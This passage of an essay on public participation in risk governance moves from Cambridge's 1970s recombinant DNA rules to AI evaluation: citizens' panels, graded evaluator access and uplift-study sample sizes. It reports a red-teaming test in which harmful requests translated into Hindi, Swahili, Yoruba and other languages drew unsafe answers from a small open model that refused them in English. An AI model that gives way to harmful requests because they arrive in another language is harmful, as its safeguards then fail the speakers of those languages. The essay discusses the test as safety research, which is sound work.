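These rules changed what laboratories measured as well as how they worked, and set a threshold for what was too dangerous to attempt. The antibiotic test was useful because a doctor treating an infected worker would need to know which drugs still worked.

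Daniel Hayes, the board's chairman by then, said that the extra safeguards came from other groups' reports and the EK2 rule from a University of Michigan study. The members' contribution was to decide how much caution the city should require. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, thought they had required too much, and said their rules would have been safe enough for P4 experiments. But Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that the board's work impressed both Meselson and George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research.

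### What happened to the Cambridge rules

*Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes what followed. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the city had forbidden experiments the NIH allowed. Interest then faded, and by 1979 the city's oversight committee had lost too many members to enforce the rules. A 1978 ordinance had also repealed the rules by accident. In 1980, Biogen, a biotechnology company that wanted to open a laboratory in Cambridge, pointed out the mistake and worked with the city to restore and extend them.

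Biogen wanted to know in advance what it would be allowed to do. Cambridge had already debated recombinant DNA, but neighbouring towns might still have that debate ahead of them. Another company, the Genetics Institute, gave up on a site in nearby Somerville after about 200 residents came to a meeting and the city seemed ready to consider a ban.

The revised ordinance passed in 1981. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*, it made companies share the cost of the enforcement staff after one councillor asked why the city should pay for the profits of private industry. A later version, the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022), keeps the NIH guidelines in force locally even if the NIH abandons them. The neighbours of the exempted chemical plants had no such protection.

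About 130 companies now hold permits for biological research in Cambridge. In *Consensus from Controversy*, Feldman and Lowe (2008) argue that the city's biosafety rules, the strictest in the country, unexpectedly helped keep the industry there. Biogen's internal documents partly support this argument, but they also show that the company badly wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, so it might have come without the rules.

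Nobody has linked a public health crisis to recombinant DNA research in Cambridge or anywhere else. Since places with looser rules also escaped harm, the scientists who thought the danger was small were probably right, and the safeguards may have prevented little. The board couldn't have known that in 1976. It let the research continue under conditions that residents had helped to write and that placed only a modest burden on the work.

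### A panel for AI

Michael John Gorman, the director of the MIT Museum, has proposed the Cambridge board as a model for AI. MIT News quotes him as saying it offers a "third path" rather than "reckless acceleration or fearful prohibition".

But the city had legal power over a building within its borders, and Harvard couldn't easily move. A company can test an AI model anywhere and release it everywhere at once, so a panel on AI would need the backing of a national government, or at least a large state. Even in 1977, councillor Barbara Ackermann warned that scientists shut out of their laboratories would do the work in basements in the next town.

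A panel that reviewed every new model would also always be late. The board spent four months on one kind of research, but in less than eight months in 2026 AI models went from first beating AISI's small practice network to breaking into its hardest one. The panel could instead set standing rules for evaluators to apply to each model. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* similarly recommends that an assembly decide in advance which values matter, how much risk is acceptable and what officials may do in an emergency. Specialists would investigate technical incidents, and the assembly would later judge whether institutions had kept to the agreed rules.

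Members would also need time to learn. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes recommendations from a one-day event. A day may be enough to find out what worries people, but the Cambridge members had months to notice where the experts disagreed and to call them back. Developers could fund a longer process through a charge like the one Cambridge introduced in 1981, as long as a public body collected the money and appointed the staff.

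### Testing without permission

Some independent tests of AI are already cheap. Gaikwad gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model anyone can download, 100 harmful requests in English and five other languages. The experiment took about two hours on a consumer computer. After Gaikwad set aside 25 requests about copyright, the model gave no unsafe answers to the remaining 75 in English, but 35 unsafe answers to the 375 requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog combined, or 9.3%. A difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

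Software translated the test's requests and judged the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the ones in Yoruba, so the exact rates aren't reliable. They still give a developer good reason to look more closely, which makes the test similar to the Louisiana buckets. But like the public red-teaming contests, the test couldn't show whether an answer would help anyone cause serious harm.

It also depended on a model that Gaikwad could run at home. Someone who tries the same thing on a company's private model may lose their account or face a lawsuit. A law could protect people who test in good faith if they follow published rules and report dangerous findings privately before publishing them. A standard method would also help, as the approved laboratory analysis did for the buckets. Even with legal protection and a standard method, independent testers would mostly find everyday harms and weak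 safeguards.

### Reports from inside and outside

Incident reports give people even less power than tests do, since someone else decides how to act on them. They also miss many people. Gaikwad points out that the main databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news, so a fraud that targets Swahili speakers may never appear in them. A reporting service would need to work in several languages and accept reports by telephone, which would add to its cost.

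The most useful reports of dangerous capabilities would probably come from people who notice them in their jobs. A bank clerk might notice that fraudsters have started using cloned voices, and a hospital technician might see a computer intrusion that moved faster than a person could. Employees of AI companies would see problems even earlier. The 1977 Cambridge ordinance required the city's committee to set up a way for laboratory staff to report violations directly to it. California's law already protects whistleblowers at AI companies, but staff also need an outside body that will act on their reports.

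### Matias and Price's five points

So far the case for these arrangements has rested mainly on fairness. In *How public involvement can improve the science of AI* (2025), Matias and Price argue that public involvement can also make an evaluation more accurate, and they identify five parts of an evaluation where it helps. *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* (2025), from HRDAG, the human rights research group that Price directs, gives examples.

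They use "equipoise" in a broader sense than the medical one, to mean that people who disagree, or who are unsure what to do, commit to a shared process and accept its outcome. An AI company and its critics could do this by agreeing before a test which result would count as dangerous. Either side would then find it harder to explain away a result it disliked.

The public can help make sure that a test measures the right thing. When members of the public helped review police records, they found allegations of sexual assault that might otherwise have been classed as something less serious, such as an improper search. A hospital that judged an AI system by its effect on spending could make a similar mistake, because spending also falls when sick people stop going to the doctor.

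People can also help work out why a system produced a particular result. A hospital technician, for example, might recognise that a model got into a simulated network through a shortcut that real staff use every day.

HRDAG and the American Civil Liberties Union examined a tool that scored families in the Pennsylvania child welfare system, and found that it unfairly labelled some of them "high risk". HRDAG says it learned from the project how valuable it is to involve the public in correcting bias.

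Finally, the people affected can help with interpretation, which means deciding what the findings imply and what should happen next.

Several of these examples come from the researchers' own projects, so they show what public involvement can do when it goes well, rather than how often it goes well. They also concern systems people had already lived with. In a test of whether an AI system helps with biological weapons, lay people could add little to measuring or explaining the result, but they could add more by agreeing on the rules beforehand and helping to decide how to respond to it.

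### Secrecy and graded access

Companies and governments have a good reason to keep the details of weapons tests secret, and the more people who read a report, the more likely it is to leak.

Outside specialists raise a milder version of the same problem, and some proposals would give them access in stages. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe three levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. At the lowest, evaluators can send the model requests and read its answers, but they receive little information about how the company built it. At the middle level, they also receive substantial information and can see some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. At the highest, they can examine all the model's internal workings, retrain it, and receive comprehensive information about it. The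 researchers suggest the lowest level for minor updates, the middle one for big improvements, and the highest when a model's abilities increase sharply or the decision to release it depends on the test.

More access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it also gives them more to leak or misuse. Someone with a model stripped of its safeguards could use it to plan a real attack. Charnock and colleagues recommend precautions from other industries, including accounts that expire, records of everything a visitor does, and supervised rooms for reading documents. They think these would probably be enough, which is reasonable for trade secrets. But a company can't recover instructions for a weapon once they are out, so the most dangerous material calls for more caution.

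Testers need enough time as well as access. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. A committee of lay people and specialists could insist on a longer testing period without seeing anything secret.

Lay people could make most of the decisions suited to them without seeing hazardous details. They don't need a recipe for a virus to say whether evaluators should give priority to attacks on hospitals, how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one danger, or how large an increase in attackers' success is too large. They also don't need one to check whether a company tested a model before releasing it, as it had promised. Specialists with clearance would have to judge whether the instructions a model gives work and whether a harmless task is a fair substitute for a dangerous one.

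Companies may also use secrecy to hide things that are only embarrassing. Inkstain's *Quoting Nathan Mathias and Megan Price* (2025) quotes Matias and Price, who describe transparency as a race between people trying to advance knowledge and people looking for new ways to block it. Any fixed list of what companies must disclose will therefore go out of date. An independent reviewer with full access would be harder to evade.

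### Setting the threshold for an uplift study

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work that a criminal could misuse. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends using a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. The evaluators might ask two groups of untrained people to make ordinary laboratory bacteria glow by inserting a gene, which is safe and easy to check. Both groups could use web searches and manuals, but only one could use the model.

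In a small pilot study, 10% of beginners succeed without the model. The evaluators then tell a citizens' panel that 10 beginners in every 100 can do this now, and ask how many would have to succeed with the model's help before the company must act. The panel might say 20 or 30. Its answer determines how large the full study has to be.

If *p*₁ is the success rate without the model and *p*₂ is the rate that the panel considers too high, the number of people needed in each group is about:

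*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test with the same 5% limit on false alarms as the dioxin study. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the increase if it is real. For a rise from 10% to 30%, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.21) ÷ 0.04, or about 59 people in each group. For a rise from 10% to 20%, it is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01, or about 196 in each group. Halving the increase that the study must detect more than triples its size. If each participant cost $1,000, the stricter panel would add about $274,000 to the study's cost.

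The panel should also help choose the study's statistical power. A study with 80% power misses a real increase of the chosen size one time in five. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends at least 95% because a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. Using 95% changes the 0.84 in the sample-size calculation to about 1.645 and raises the required sample sizes to 98 and 325 per group.

The same paper suggests, as an example, that evaluators might look for a success rate at least five times as high with the model as without it. If 10% of beginners succeed without the model, half would have to succeed with it. A study designed to detect that change with 95% power would need only about 28 people per group, but it would miss a tripling of the success rate about half the time. A panel might well find a tripling unacceptable. There is no statistical reason to prefer a threshold of five to one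 of three, so the people at risk have as good a claim as anyone to choose it.

Medicine has a precedent for consulting non-experts. *Starting a conversation about estimands with public partners involved in clinical trials* describes a tool that statisticians and members of the public wrote together to explain an estimand, the exact quantity a trial sets out to estimate. The group unanimously supported involving the public in choosing it. People who had agreed to help write such a tool were likely to support this, but their work does suggest that lay people can discuss the choice once someone explains the terms.

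The panel and the specialists would also have to agree in advance on what to do about an unclear result. Say the panel chose 30%, the evaluators recruited 59 people for each group, and 6 succeeded without the model and 12 with it. The difference of about 10 percentage points isn't statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about −3 to 23 points. That range extends past the panel's limit of a 20-point rise, so the study hasn't ruled out a dangerous model. If the company only has to act on a significant result, it can release the model. If it has to show that the increase is below the limit, it must run a larger study or add safeguards first. The panel should also decide which side has to prove its case.

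Specialists would still make most of the other decisions. They would choose the stand-in task and check how well it predicts success at the dangerous one, bring out the model's full ability, assign people to groups, grade the results without knowing who had used the model, and analyze them. Some of these choices could make the panel's threshold meaningless. If the specialists picked a task so easy that 90% of beginners succeeded without help, the success rate couldn't rise by 20 points however capable the model was. The panel should see the pilot results before it sets the threshold, and should be able to ask for a different task.
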